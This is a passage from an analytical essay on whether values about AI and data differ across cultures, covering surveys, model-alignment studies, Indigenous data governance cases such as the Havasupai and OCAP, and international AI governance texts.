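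Many of the experts' complaints were about power and infrastructure. They said that companies prefer to work with communities that have smartphones and reliable electricity, collect data without consent, and rely on content moderators who watch violent material with no labour protection. A Kenyan expert felt left behind because no chatbot answered in Swahili. Someone with ordinary ideas about fairness could object to all of this, and an American moderator would probably object to the same working conditions. In these cases, people seem to want the same things as people elsewhere but to be in a worse position to get them.

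### The Moral Machine

The most famous attempt to compare moral preferences worldwide is *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Awad and colleagues built a website that showed visitors a self-driving car about to crash. Visitors chose which of two groups would die, such as elderly pedestrians or a family in the car. Millions of people in 233 countries and territories made 40 million of these decisions, in ten languages.

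Most visitors would save humans before animals, larger groups before smaller ones and the young before the old. They also tended to spare law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers. The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters, which Awad and colleagues called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was stronger in the Southern cluster, which includes much of Latin America, than in the Eastern one, which includes many Asian countries. Nearly half a million visitors also gave their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. According to MIT News, answers differed markedly between the regional clusters but not by these personal characteristics.

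The experiment's design limits how well it supports the claim that cultures have distinct moral views. The visitors were volunteers with internet access and an interest in the subject, so they may not resemble their compatriots. Every dilemma forced a choice between two groups, so someone who thinks a car should ignore age could not say so, and their answers still counted towards the totals. The clusters are based on national averages, which do not show how much people within a country disagreed. The weak effect of demographics is not evidence that they agreed, because people of the same age and income can still have different views. A majority can also be wrong, and if most visitors from some country had preferred to save executives over homeless people, carmakers would still have no good reason to build that preference into their cars.

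The experiment provides almost no evidence about data ethics. Knowing that a woman would swerve to save a child does not show whether she would let an insurer buy her own child's medical records. Questions about data usually involve consent, the purpose of collection and the power one party has over another, often for years. The crash dilemmas leave out all of these and assume that the consequences of each choice are certain. At most, the experiment provides an example of average moral preferences varying by region.

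### What people want from AI rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report an experiment that bears more directly on the dispute. In December 2025, they asked 14,239 adults in seven countries to each compare nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each for the workplace, policing and war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Random variation lets researchers estimate how much each feature adds to a proposal's chance of being chosen.

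In all seven countries, most people thought that AI needs regulation. Across the whole sample, proposals for safety did 12 percentage points better than proposals for innovation, about four times the gap for either of the other features. The results for each country were as follows.

| Country | Safety or innovation? | Governments or firms? | International or national? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
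| China | No significant preference, leaning to safety | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No significant preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No significant preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

People in these countries had fairly similar views on what the rules should aim for but differed more on who should make them. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to private rule-makers where the state is less able to govern complex technologies, as is perhaps the case in Brazil and South Africa. They also suggest that people in the two leading AI powers may be less keen on international rules because of their countries' competitive position. Both explanations are based on countries'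 circumstances and don't require deep differences in values. They are plausible, but seven countries are too few to test them properly.

The result for safety is less informative than it seems, because the proposals referred only to protecting people "against AI harms". A respondent in Shanghai might have been thinking of fraud and a respondent in Berlin of government surveillance, and both would have counted as favouring safety. Broad codes cause the same problem in comparisons of guidelines, and it also affects larger surveys. In a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 70 percent said that AI needs regulation, as The New Times reported in 2025. Such broad support gives legislators little help in deciding what the rules should require.

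Recent evidence on privacy itself is thinner. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each participant chose eleven times between two AI systems, each displaying four of the eleven principles from the 2019 review of guidelines. The researchers used these choices to calculate a weight for each principle, with solidarity set at zero. Privacy had the highest overall weight (0.23), ahead of fairness (0.18) and transparency (0.16). Solidarity and sustainability came last.

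Privacy's weight was 0.37 in Australia, 0.23 in Germany and 0.08 in China, where it ranked fifth. This may well reflect a real difference in priorities, though careless answers could explain part of the gap. The Chinese participants came from a different online panel, and most of their weights were lower, as they would be if they had chosen more carelessly. But carelessness alone would shrink all the weights in about the same proportion, and privacy's shrank more than fairness's. The exact order of the principles is uncertain because there were only 205 Chinese participants.

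The experiment also can't test the claim that people outside the West understand privacy collectively. Participants read that "user privacy is respected" and that user data is secure. A person could equally choose a system described this way to keep a household's affairs from outsiders or to keep secrets from the household.

Participants' priorities varied with the setting as well as the country. Carroll and colleagues randomly assigned participants to imagine receiving medical treatment, applying for a bank loan or taking a course taught by AI. Those imagining a loan application put fairness first, while those imagining treatment gave more weight than others to avoiding harm. Because the assignment was random, this difference must come from the situation rather than the participants' cultures. A country where people mostly encounter AI through lenders could therefore appear to have different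 values from one where they mostly encounter it in hospitals.

### Differences within countries

Carroll and colleagues then set nationality aside and sorted the participants by their choices alone. They found four types:

- 47 percent had almost no preferences, except that somebody should take responsibility for failures;
- 32 percent gave moderate weight to nearly all the principles;
- 13 percent cared about privacy far more than anything else;
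- 8 percent put avoiding harm first.

Chinese participants were more likely than others to belong to the largest group and Australians less likely, but nationality only loosely predicted which group a participant belonged to. The privacy enthusiasts were spread across several countries, so a system designed for them would suit some people in each of those countries and disappoint others.

Researchers can measure how much nationality matters by comparing two kinds of variation:

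share between countries = variance of the country averages / total variance of individual answers

Suppose two countries of equal size vote on a rule about data sharing, and 60 percent support it in one and 40 percent in the other. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the total variance is 0.25. The two countries' averages, 0.6 and 0.4, each lie 0.1 from the overall average, so their variance is 0.01. Differences between the countries therefore account for 0.01/0.25, or 4 percent, of the total variance, and disagreement within each country accounts for the other 96 percent.

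*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey on military uses of AI in nine countries, found that differences between countries accounted for 4.8 percent of the variation in answers. The country-level variance fell by almost half after accounting for individual attitudes, such as optimism about AI and hawkishness. Countries differ partly because they have different proportions of optimists and hawks, who can be found everywhere.

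Figures like these undermine any claim that a national culture has one view of AI, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that countries may need different laws. In the imaginary vote, a share of only 4 percent is enough for the rule to pass in one country and fail in the other. A government can cite that result as a reason to legislate differently, but it cannot say that its people agree, because 40 percent of them voted the other way.

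Dividing people by their values instead of their nationality does not produce agreement either. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, used provisional data from the latest round of the World Values Survey, which has compared beliefs across countries for decades. It covered 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories. Of the 33,803 who gave an opinion on whether AI is good or bad for humanity, 57 percent thought it good. Flanders and Nungsari sorted the respondents into eleven groups with similar values and social positions, without using their opinions of AI. Approval ranged from 49 percent among "religious social traditionalists" to 62 percent among "secular private-choice individualists", yet three other religious groups were at about 60 percent. Membership of a group accounted for only 0.7 percent of the variation in opinion. (This figure compares types of people, so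 it does not measure the same thing as the 4.8 percent between countries.)

The best predictor of approval was the belief that science and technology make the world better. It was among the leading predictors in all 24 places, although its strength varied. Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco were exceptions to the general pattern. Their approval averaged 66 percent, higher than elsewhere, but taken together they showed no clear link between optimism about science and approval of AI. When Flanders and Nungsari trained a statistical model on the other 23 samples and used it to predict opinions in one of these countries, it did little better than chance. People there may favour AI for reasons that are less common in Sweden or Canada. These results call for some caution because many respondents, particularly in Indonesia and Egypt, had not heard of AI and so gave no opinion.

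Social scientists have argued for years about whether nations are the right unit for comparing values. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reviews the debate. Fischer and Schwartz concluded in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues argued in 2021 that nations shape values more than shared religions or social groups do. Alemán and Woods raised a problem for both sides in 2016, warning that the value scales in the World Values Survey do not measure the same thing everywhere and that comparisons are safe only among rich, post-industrial democracies. If they are right, some of the apparent differences between countries come from how people read the questions.

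People do not always equate culture with nationality. For *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026), van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues at Google surveyed people in parts of Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas about what culture means to them and how AI should represent it. They advise developers to look beyond geography to things like religion and tradition. This is sensible, though the eleven groups in the World Values Survey data show that a shared religion doesn't guarantee shared opinions either.

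### Which people AI models agree with

One way to check whether a product carries values across borders is to give AI models the same survey questions as people and compare the answers. Wightman and colleagues put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, made by OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. They asked each question 20 times, in English, and took the most common answer. They then dropped eight questions that some models would not answer and compared the rest with the responses of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. For each question, they calculated:

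similarity = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of possible answers

Averaging the results gave a score between 0 and 1 for every pair of a person and a model. On average, Swedes were closest to the models and Bulgarians furthest, with a gap of 0.09. On a question with ten possible answers, that is a little less than one step. The gaps between social groups were smaller. The models were about 0.05 closer to Protestants than to Muslims or Eastern Orthodox Christians, and about 0.04 closer to people who live comfortably on their income than to those who find it very hard to get by. They were also closer to people with more education.

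The pattern was similar for American, French and Chinese models, so a model doesn't simply reproduce the values of its developer's country. Switching to a supplier from another country may therefore not change much. A likely reason is that the companies train their models on much of the same internet text, but the study did not test this.

A person's country alone accounted for 15 to 22 percent of the variation in similarity for most of the models, and for 7 to 28 percent across all of them. Fifteen social characteristics, including education, income and religion, together accounted for about as much as country. Country and these characteristics combined accounted for 28 to 43 percent. These shares are much larger than the 4.8 percent for military AI, but they concern people's similarity to a model rather than their views on a single issue. Averaging dozens of answers also reduces the effect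 of individual quirks, which makes differences between countries more visible.

Country explained much less for most of the models when the analysis used only the 21 questions that described a fictional person with a particular value and asked how similar the respondent was to that person. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the wider set of questions, which includes opinions on political issues, may reflect a country's political climate and media as well as its values. If so, people in Sofia and Stockholm may be more alike in what they care about than in what they think of their governments. This would fit the idea that many people want similar things under different conditions, although the evidence is indirect and limited to Europe and Israel.

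A company that built its health app's assistant on one of these models might therefore export opinions closer to those of a prosperous Swede than of a poor Bulgarian. It is unclear how much this would matter, because people rarely ask chatbots to fill in questionnaires, and a model that picks a middling answer on a survey may still give strongly worded advice about a family quarrel. Survey answers also can't show whether a system makes more mistakes for some users than for others. Finding that out requires auditing the product in use.

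Developers can try to correct the skew by telling a model which country its user lives in. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier test of five OpenAI GPT models, whose answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. With later versions, naming a country in the prompt brought the answers closer to local survey results for 71 to 81 percent of countries but did not remove the Western default.

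This remedy works only if the model accurately represents what people in the country think. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compared newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba with survey data from 40 countries. The models were good at placing countries near their most recent positions on a map of values, but unreliable about how those values had changed. This is a serious weakness on a subject like privacy in Thailand, where Hongladarom saw attitudes changing. Even a model that perfectly reproduced the current national average would misrepresent everyone who disagrees with the majority, such as gay users of a chatbot that repeats their neighbours' prejudices.

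## Communities that wrote their own data rules

Some communities have gone beyond stating preferences in surveys and interviews and have written their own data rules, often after outsiders' research went wrong. Most of the well-known examples come from Indigenous peoples, who have used such rules to turn the claim of Indigenous data sovereignty into specific conditions that researchers can be checked against.

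The evidence about these rules comes mainly from case reports, each describing one dispute in detail. A good case report can establish that a harm happened and explain how a standard that seemed adequate allowed it. Case reports cannot show how common such harms are, because studies without disputes rarely get written up. They also usually lack a comparison group, so if researchers behave better after a community adopts a code, the cause may be the code or a general improvement in research ethics.

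### The Havasupai and Arizona State University

The Havasupai are a tribe of about 650 people who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. In 1989, one of them asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University who had worked with the tribe since 1963, to look into an apparent diabetes epidemic. The Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008) recounts what followed, taking disputed facts in the tribe's favour, as the law required at that stage of the case. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her the Havasupai would probably not be interested, but she almost immediately applied for a grant to study it. Between 1990 and 1992, more than 200 Havasupai gave blood. The researchers soon concluded that diabetes was spreading too fast for genes to be the cause.

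Scientists at ASU and elsewhere went on using the samples for at least four doctoral dissertations and a number of papers, on subjects including schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migrations from Asia to North America. The migration research contradicts the Havasupai belief that they originated in the Grand Canyon. In March 2003, Carletta Tilousi, a tribal member, attended a student's dissertation defence and asked how he had obtained the donors' permission, but she did not get a clear answer.

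Individual informed consent was the standard that failed. According to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*, the donors signed a form that let researchers "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", but believed the research would only be about diabetes. The form's literal wording covers schizophrenia, but it is hard to see how it covers prehistoric migration. Markow denied wrongdoing, and pointed out after the case ended that a federal judge had dismissed the claim about lack of informed consent.

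A clearer consent form would have solved only part of the problem. A paper about Havasupai origins concerns every member of the tribe, including those who never gave blood, and a consent form signed by one donor gives the others no way to object.

The Havasupai Tribe's first written response was a May 2003 banishment order that barred ASU's professors and employees from the reservation. The tribe later demanded $50 million, and 52 members sued separately. A trial court dismissed both cases over defects in the letters announcing the claims. The appeals court revived them in 2008 without deciding whether anyone had broken consent rules. In their settlement announcement, the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) listed an apology, the return of the samples, payments to 41 people and joint projects, including fundraising for a clinic and a high school. Bloomberg Law's *Settlement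 Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010) puts the total payments at $700,000, about $17,000 each.

The settlement set no legal precedent. Nanibaa' Garrison interviewed geneticists and the chairs of ethics review boards at American institutions to find out whether the case had changed research anyway. They had become more aware of Indigenous concerns but saw no direct effect on their own work, except that they felt they needed to obtain broad consent or avoid Indigenous communities. Neither reaction helps the Havasupai much, because a broadly worded form was part of the original problem, and researchers who avoid the tribe will not find out why its members have diabetes.

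### Tribal review and the Navajo moratorium

Many tribes in the United States now regulate research themselves. *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* describes tribal research codes, review boards and community-level ethics reviews. Tribes can enforce these on their own land because they can keep researchers out. It is less clear how a tribe can protect members who live elsewhere. A hospital in Phoenix could recruit a Havasupai patient without asking the tribal council, and the results could reveal something about the whole tribe.

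The Navajo Nation took a stricter approach in 2002, before the Havasupai dispute became public, by declaring a moratorium on genetic research within its boundaries. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *The Future of Genomic Justice for Marginalized Communities* (2024) reports that the moratorium was still in place 22 years later. It describes the Navajo, the largest Indigenous group in the country, as excluded from genomic research, although those who live outside the boundaries can join studies there. The moratorium adds to an existing shortage of Indigenous participants, who make up less than 0.05 percent of people in genetic studies worldwide, according to *Perspectives on Genetic Research*.

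Genetic research has helped Navajo families. In the year the moratorium began, scientists reported the mutation that causes an immune disorder affecting about one in 2,000 Navajo babies, which is fatal without treatment. Knowing the mutation makes it easier to diagnose babies and to tell parents whether they carry it. Nobody knows how many similar discoveries or misuses of blood samples the moratorium has prevented.

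The Navajo Nation's moratorium on genetic research also binds Navajo people who disagree with it. A mother whose child has an unexplained illness cannot enrol the child in a genetic study at a clinic on Navajo land, even if she has read the consent form carefully and wants to take part. The council has made that decision for her while protecting her neighbours from exploitation. This may be justified, since one family's DNA reveals something about its relatives, but accounts of tribal sovereignty often leave out the choice she loses.

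### OCAP in Canada

First Nations, the largest group of Indigenous peoples in Canada, had a similar experience with blood samples. In the 1980s, the geneticist Richard Ward collected blood from nearly 900 Nuu-chah-nulth people on Vancouver Island for a study of arthritis. He later took the samples to universities in the United States and England and used them to study ancestry. The samples did not return to Canada until 2004.

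First Nations leaders also complained that they lacked useful data. In 1994, the federal government began three large surveys that would follow Canadians' health, incomes and children over many years, but left out people who lived on reserves. First Nations and Inuit organizations ran their own health survey in 1997. The next year, its steering committee worked out principles of ownership, control and access, and First Nations later added possession to make OCAP:

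- **Ownership:** a community owns information about itself collectively, much as a person owns his or her personal information.
- **Control:** the community has a say at every stage of research, from the choice of questions to publication.
- **Access:** the community can obtain data about itself wherever that data is, and can decide who else may use it.
- **Possession:** the community, or a body it trusts, physically holds the data.

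Possession makes ownership, control and access easier to enforce. The Nuu-chah-nulth could have claimed to own their blood samples, but the claim would have been hard to enforce while the samples were in a freezer in Oxford.

OCAP fills a gap in ordinary privacy law, which mostly protects identifiable individuals. Suppose a report found that a third of the adults on a named reserve drank heavily. It would identify nobody, so it might well be lawful, but an employer in the next town could use it to reject every applicant from the reserve. Under OCAP, the community could have discussed the finding with the researchers before publication.

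OCAP, which is not a law, depends mostly on contracts and funding for its influence. In 2010, Canada's three federal research agencies adopted an ethics policy that requires researchers to engage with any Indigenous community whose welfare their study is likely to affect. The policy refers to OCAP but does not make all of it compulsory. A university that ignores the policy can lose federal money, which is a stronger incentive than most ethics codes provide.

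The principles have enabled research as well as restricted it. First Nations have repeated their health survey several times, and since 2010 their own organization, the First Nations Information Governance Centre, has looked after the national data. In 2012, the Chiefs of Ontario signed an agreement with ICES, a research institute that holds the province's health records, allowing analysts to link those records to the federal register of First Nations people. The partners used the linked data for a 2019 report on diabetes. The Havasupai had wanted a similar study in 1989. The Ontario study suggests that community control need not halt research, though it does not prove that OCAP produces more or better research than other rules would.

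### The San Code and ethics dumping

The San are peoples of southern Africa whose ancestors lived by hunting and gathering. In 2010, an international team published genetic data from four San men in Namibia. The researchers had ethics approval and the men's recorded consent, but San organizations objected that nobody had consulted them and that the published material included private and demeaning details. They already had reason to distrust researchers. In the 1990s, a South African government laboratory had patented an appetite suppressant from hoodia, a plant that San hunters chewed to stave off hunger. The laboratory agreed to share the income with the San only after a public campaign.

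People often classify such complaints as ethics dumping, a term the European Commission introduced in 2013. Researchers engage in ethics dumping when they do a study in a poorer country that they could not ethically do at home. They may do so deliberately, to escape strict rules, or because they do not know enough about local conditions to recognize the harm.

If the genome study's team had recruited a volunteer in Chicago, an American ethics committee would not normally have required anyone else's permission. On Navajo land, the team would have needed the consent of the Navajo government. The San in Namibia had no government of their own that could refuse. The comparison suggests they lacked an authority with power over access, and stricter enforcement of individual consent would not have supplied one.

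In 2017, the South African San Council published the San Code of Research Ethics, developed with TRUST, an EU-funded project on ethics dumping. The code has five headings: respect, honesty, justice and fairness, care, and process. Honesty requires researchers to explain their work in plain language without hiding its purpose. Justice and fairness include giving the San some benefit, such as training or paid work as translators and research assistants. Process requires researchers to bring their proposals to the San and follow the Council's procedure from the first idea to publication.

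The code depends largely on researchers agreeing to follow it, but the TRUST project, whose partners included San representatives, also wrote a more general code for research in poor countries. The European Commission made this second code a reference document for its research funding in 2018, so people who have never worked with the San may have to take account of norms that San leaders helped write.

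The code's coverage is limited because the Council represents San communities in South Africa, while most San live in Botswana and Namibia. The four men in the genome study were Namibian, so the code might not have protected them even if it had existed in 2010.

### FAIR data and the CARE principles

Researchers who ask a community's permission to collect data may later put it in an archive that anyone can search. In 2016, a group of scientists and publishers proposed the FAIR principles to make such archives easier to use, especially by computers. Indigenous researchers and their allies objected that FAIR covers the technical qualities of data but leaves out history and power. In response, they drafted the CARE principles at a workshop in Botswana in 2018 and published them the next year through the Global Indigenous Data Alliance.

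The difference is easiest to see in an example. Suppose ASU had decided to put its Havasupai genetic data in a public archive.

| Principle | Requirement | For the Havasupai data |
|---|---|---|
| Findable | Catalogue the data clearly. | A geneticist in Berlin can find it with a search. |
| Accessible | State how people can obtain it. | The archive explains whether users need permission. |
| Interoperable | Use common formats. | Software can combine it with DNA from Siberia. |
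| Reusable | Document it and attach a licence. | Other scientists know what they may do with it. |
| Collective benefit | Let Indigenous peoples gain from the data. | Diabetes research comes before studies of only academic interest. |
| Authority to control | Respect their right to govern it. | The tribe decides whether the data goes into the archive at all. |
| Responsibility | Show how its use supports them. | Users report back and help to train Havasupai researchers. |
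| Ethics | Judge harm and benefit from their point of view. | A migration study counts as possibly harmful. |

If ASU had followed only FAIR, the data would have been better organized and the migration research easier. But FAIR does not require data to be open to everyone. An archive can meet the "accessible" requirement by stating that users must apply to the tribal council. FAIR and CARE are therefore compatible, and supporters of CARE recommend using both. They conflict in practice when a funder or journal insists that anyone may reuse the data for any purpose.

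UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on open science mentions CARE alongside FAIR, and some museums and archives attach labels that list a community's conditions of use. A label cannot stop anyone from downloading a file, and CARE has no enforcement body. *Indigenous Data Sovereignty in Genomics and Human Genetics* (Halmai, Taitingfong and colleagues, 2025) recommends building Indigenous authority into genomic studies from the design stage, and argues that this increases benefits and reduces harms. The Ontario diabetes study fits this argument. A proper test would compare similar projects with and without such arrangements, which is difficult because communities that negotiate good agreements probably also have more lawyers, money and trusted researchers.

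### Knowledge that is not for everyone

The conflict between openness and community control goes back to the early internet. *Culture and participation in development of CMC* (Turk and Trees, 1998), presented at the first conference on culture and technology, described a heritage information system for an Aboriginal community in Western Australia. Ess recounts that the Ngaluma, Injibandi and Banjima people had rules about who may hold certain knowledge and about not speaking the names of the dead. The designers' usual commitment to equal access would have broken those rules, because a search engine that shows everyone the same results does not limit knowledge to the people allowed to hold it.

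These rules differ from privacy in the usual sense. A sacred story may contain no personal data and still be forbidden to most people, including most members of the community. Data protection law offers the story little protection because it would treat it as harmless.

Turk and Trees designed the system with residents of Roebourne, a town of about 1,600 people. In *Appropriate computer-mediated communication*, they explain that they looked for ways to protect secret and sacred information. Other Aboriginal groups reached similar solutions. The Communication Initiative describes a knowledge centre that planned three levels of access: public (green), private (yellow) and secret (red). At first its staff entered only green material, such as the habitats and medicinal uses of plants, and left the harder private and secret material for later.

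A more lasting example began in 2007 in Tennant Creek, where the Warumungu community worked with Kimberly Christen and others on a digital archive called Mukurtu. *Does Information Really Want to be Free?* (Christen, 2012) uses the archive to challenge the assumption that sharing is always better. The developers then turned it into software that lets any Indigenous community write its own access rules. This makes it one of the few technologies in these disputes that communities can adopt without also adopting its first users' norms.

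Access rules in software may still cause trouble within a community. An elder who knows a young woman can decide that she is ready to hear a story, but a database applies whatever permissions somebody entered, perhaps years ago. Whoever has the administrator's password can also settle a disagreement that people once had to talk through.

### Did Kiribati refuse the internet?

Ess writes that "the Solomon Islands' Kiribati people rejected internet access altogether" because their ideas about knowledge and reality conflicted with those of Western designers. However, the study he cites does not describe a refusal, and Kiribati is an independent republic, not part of the Solomon Islands.

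In *Outside the net*, Sofield (2006) found that Kiribati was not pursuing information technology "actively – or indeed at all". He suggested that a conservative culture and a paternalistic style of government were responsible, and wrote of "barriers" to uptake. But people who face barriers have not necessarily rejected the technology, and a government can show no interest in the internet without asking its citizens whether they want it.

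High prices are another possible explanation. In Kiribati in 2012, a slow internet connection cost US$500 a month, plus $400 for installation, while the average income was about $5 a day (World Bank, 2012). A month's internet therefore cost more than three months' income. There was only one provider, and most people either had no access to communication technology or could not afford it, according to the World Bank's *Kiribati telecommunications and ICT development project* (2012).

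Vanuatu, another Pacific country of scattered islands that relied on satellites, offers a rough comparison with Kiribati. After Vanuatu let in new providers in 2008, prices fell, and by 2012 more than 70 percent of its people had a mobile phone. In Kiribati, where services cost four to nine times as much, the figure was 14 percent. The two countries differ in other ways, and these prices are from years after the research that Ess cites, so the comparison cannot show what people in Kiribati wanted in the 1990s. But it makes a refusal on philosophical grounds look doubtful, as does the arrival of 3G in Kiribati in 2013 and of faster mobile internet in its capital at the end of 2015, both recorded in ITU's *Country Profile Kiribati*.

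A government or charity that mistakenly believed in the refusal would leave the islands alone out of respect, even though many islanders may have needed a cheaper connection.

### An African data ethics framework

The cases so far concern rules that particular peoples made after particular disputes. Barrett, Okolo and colleagues (2025), in *African Data Ethics*, looked more broadly for moral values that came from, or had priority in, sub-Saharan communities. They collected 50 documents on African philosophy, information ethics, AI ethics and technology design. The first author marked relevant passages, grouped them into themes, and repeated the process after adding documents to fill gaps. This produced 19 minor principles under six major ones: challenge power asymmetries, assert data self-determination, invest in local data institutions and infrastructure, use communalist practices, put marginalized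 communities at the centre, and uphold the common good.

On this account, the outside standard that failed is a style of data ethics focused on social good, with no attention to who profits. A common complaint in the documents is that foreign companies benefit most from African data and labour. The framework therefore includes people's ownership of the data that describes them, and restitution when a system harms them. Its distinctive idea of consultation follows some African traditions, in which elders discuss an issue until they all agree instead of taking a vote. A project team using this model would need a decision that most people favour, that serves the common good and that fits each participant's morals. The team would also record dissent.

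Other parts of the framework overlap with global principles. Its principle of dignity draws on African philosophies of personhood, but also on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A supporter of global principles could accept most of the framework's aims and disagree only about ownership, restitution and who is in charge.

Barrett and colleagues compared their 19 minor principles with seven other frameworks, including ones by feminists, Western technology powers, Muslim data scientists and supporters of CARE. No framework covered more than 13 of the 19 principles (68 percent). All seven included the common good and some form of community consensus, but none discussed remote and rural communities.

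This comparison probably exaggerates how distinctive the African framework is. That framework pools ideas from 50 documents, while each of the others comes from a single paper, so it would be surprising if one of them had covered everything. Nobody checked how many of the feminist or Muslim principles are missing from the African list, either. The omission of rural communities is more telling, because a document's length can't easily explain it and so many Africans live in the countryside.

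The framework is also further from a community's own rules than its title suggests, because researchers at American institutions wrote it. The first author, who is Jamaican-American, acknowledges that she may have misunderstood some of the perspectives she describes. The researchers call the framework an introduction to notable ideas and plan to ask African practitioners to evaluate it. No African body has to follow it, so there are no outcomes to report yet.

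Masakhane, a collective that builds datasets and language models for African languages, sets its own terms. It trains new contributors, holds weekly meetings open to anyone, and prohibits "parachute research", in which scientists from rich countries collect what they need and leave. Its members can enforce this ban on their own projects by refusing to work with researchers who break it.

But developing a system locally does little for people who do not want it used on them. BACE, a start-up led by an African woman, built a facial recognition system for use in Ghana and collected images from local people so that it would recognize Black faces more reliably than foreign products did. The system met the needs of banks, which wanted to prevent fraud, but Barrett and colleagues ask whether anyone checked that the community was comfortable with being identified in this way.

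### Members against their own authorities

The African framework is unusual in addressing abuse by local rulers in its first principle. Many of the scholars it draws on accuse African governments of replacing colonial rulers but keeping their methods. Some governments have shut down the internet, and Ethiopia, Uganda and Zimbabwe have used Chinese technology to monitor their citizens. Digital identity systems can force people to choose between their privacy and the services they need. Requiring data to stay in the country would leave it within reach of such governments.

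Members of smaller communities can clash with their leaders too. In 2013, Canada passed a law requiring First Nations to publish their audited accounts and the pay of their chiefs and councillors. Many leaders opposed it as an intrusion on self-government, and the Onion Lake Cree Nation, on the border of Saskatchewan and Alberta, refused to comply, arguing in part that publication would harm its businesses. A new federal government later stopped enforcing the law, so Charmaine Stick, a member who had gone on hunger strike to find out how the leaders were spending the community's money, went to court herself. A judge ordered the nation to publish in 2017, and an appeals court upheld the order the next year.

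Most First Nations did publish their accounts, so Onion Lake is no more typical than ASU. But the case shows an ambiguity in OCAP. The council could say that it was exercising the community's control over information about itself, while Stick could say that she was entitled to access as a member of the community. The four principles do not establish whether control takes priority over access, or who decides when a council and a member disagree. Stick got the accounts because a Canadian court applied a law that her own leaders had rejected as an imposition.

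## How laws and international agreements treat local differences

Charmaine Stick got to see the accounts because a Canadian statute took priority over her council's wishes. Governments that negotiate international texts on data and AI similarly have to decide whether a shared norm or a local one prevails when the two conflict. The answer is usually in the operative clauses, which set out what the parties should or must do. A preamble can include praise for cultural diversity that obliges no one to act.

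### Who wrote the main texts

Five texts on AI come up most often in this dispute: UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Council of Europe's convention on AI (the only treaty of the five), the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), and a guide by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

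| Text | Who took part | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation | Appointed experts, then governments | Voluntary |
| OECD principles | More than 50 experts, then member governments | A political commitment, not legally binding |
| Council of Europe convention | 46 member states, the EU and 11 other states | Binding on those that ratify it, once it is in force |
| African Union strategy | The Union's commission, with regional and UN bodies | Not binding |
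| ASEAN guide | Officials from ten states, with comments from companies | Voluntary |

All 193 countries then in UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. But only 48 member states, about a quarter, replied when UNESCO asked for comments on a draft in September 2020, according to the *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021). The United States was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

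The OECD has 38 members, most of them rich. Other countries can sign up to its AI principles, but the OECD (2024) counted only 47 adherents, including the EU, in May 2024. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, invited the United States, Japan, Canada and several Latin American countries to negotiate its AI convention. No African government took part, nor did China or India. When Canada and Japan signed, the Council of Europe explained that companies, academics and civil-society groups had contributed as observers.

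The regional texts are not purely local either. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) acknowledges technical and financial support from UNESCO, so it is not independent of UNESCO's own texts. Reuters reported in October 2023 that ASEAN had sent its draft to Meta, IBM and Google for comment.

### Human rights before custom

Paragraph 65 of UNESCO's recommendation most directly answers whether human rights or local customs take priority. It says states should make sure that people who build or use AI respect human rights law. States should fully consider local customs and religious traditions when they do this, but "with due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights". A government may therefore let custom influence how it protects a right, but may not use custom to cancel the right. Ess reached a similar position after Wong's objections.

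Several other paragraphs allow local judgment. Groups may define "quality of life" for themselves, as long as their definition violates nobody's rights. When principles conflict, people should assess the situation in context, and any limit on a right must pass much the same test that Chatham House described.

UNESCO's recommendation is more definite about medical data. Developers of health systems should consider a patient's relationships with her family, and the people whose data a system analyses should know about it and give informed consent. The health app's shared account meets both conditions, but the household account fails the second because the father consents for his adult daughter. UNESCO thus settles a case that several of the philosophical positions left open, though only for countries and companies that choose to follow the recommendation.

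The UNESCO text is less clear about communities smaller than a state. Paragraph 46 allows states to regulate data that people generate in their territory or send through it. Paragraph 47 also calls for respect, "where relevant", for Indigenous peoples' self-governance of their data. The two paragraphs conflict if a government wants the health records of a people that has decided to withhold them, and UNESCO does not rank one above the other.

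Under one clause, companies from countries with ethical standards for AI should keep to those standards when they export to countries without any, while also obeying local law. A French firm selling hiring software abroad would then be expected to keep testing it for bias. But those tests would also apply French ideas about fairness in a country where nobody had chosen them.

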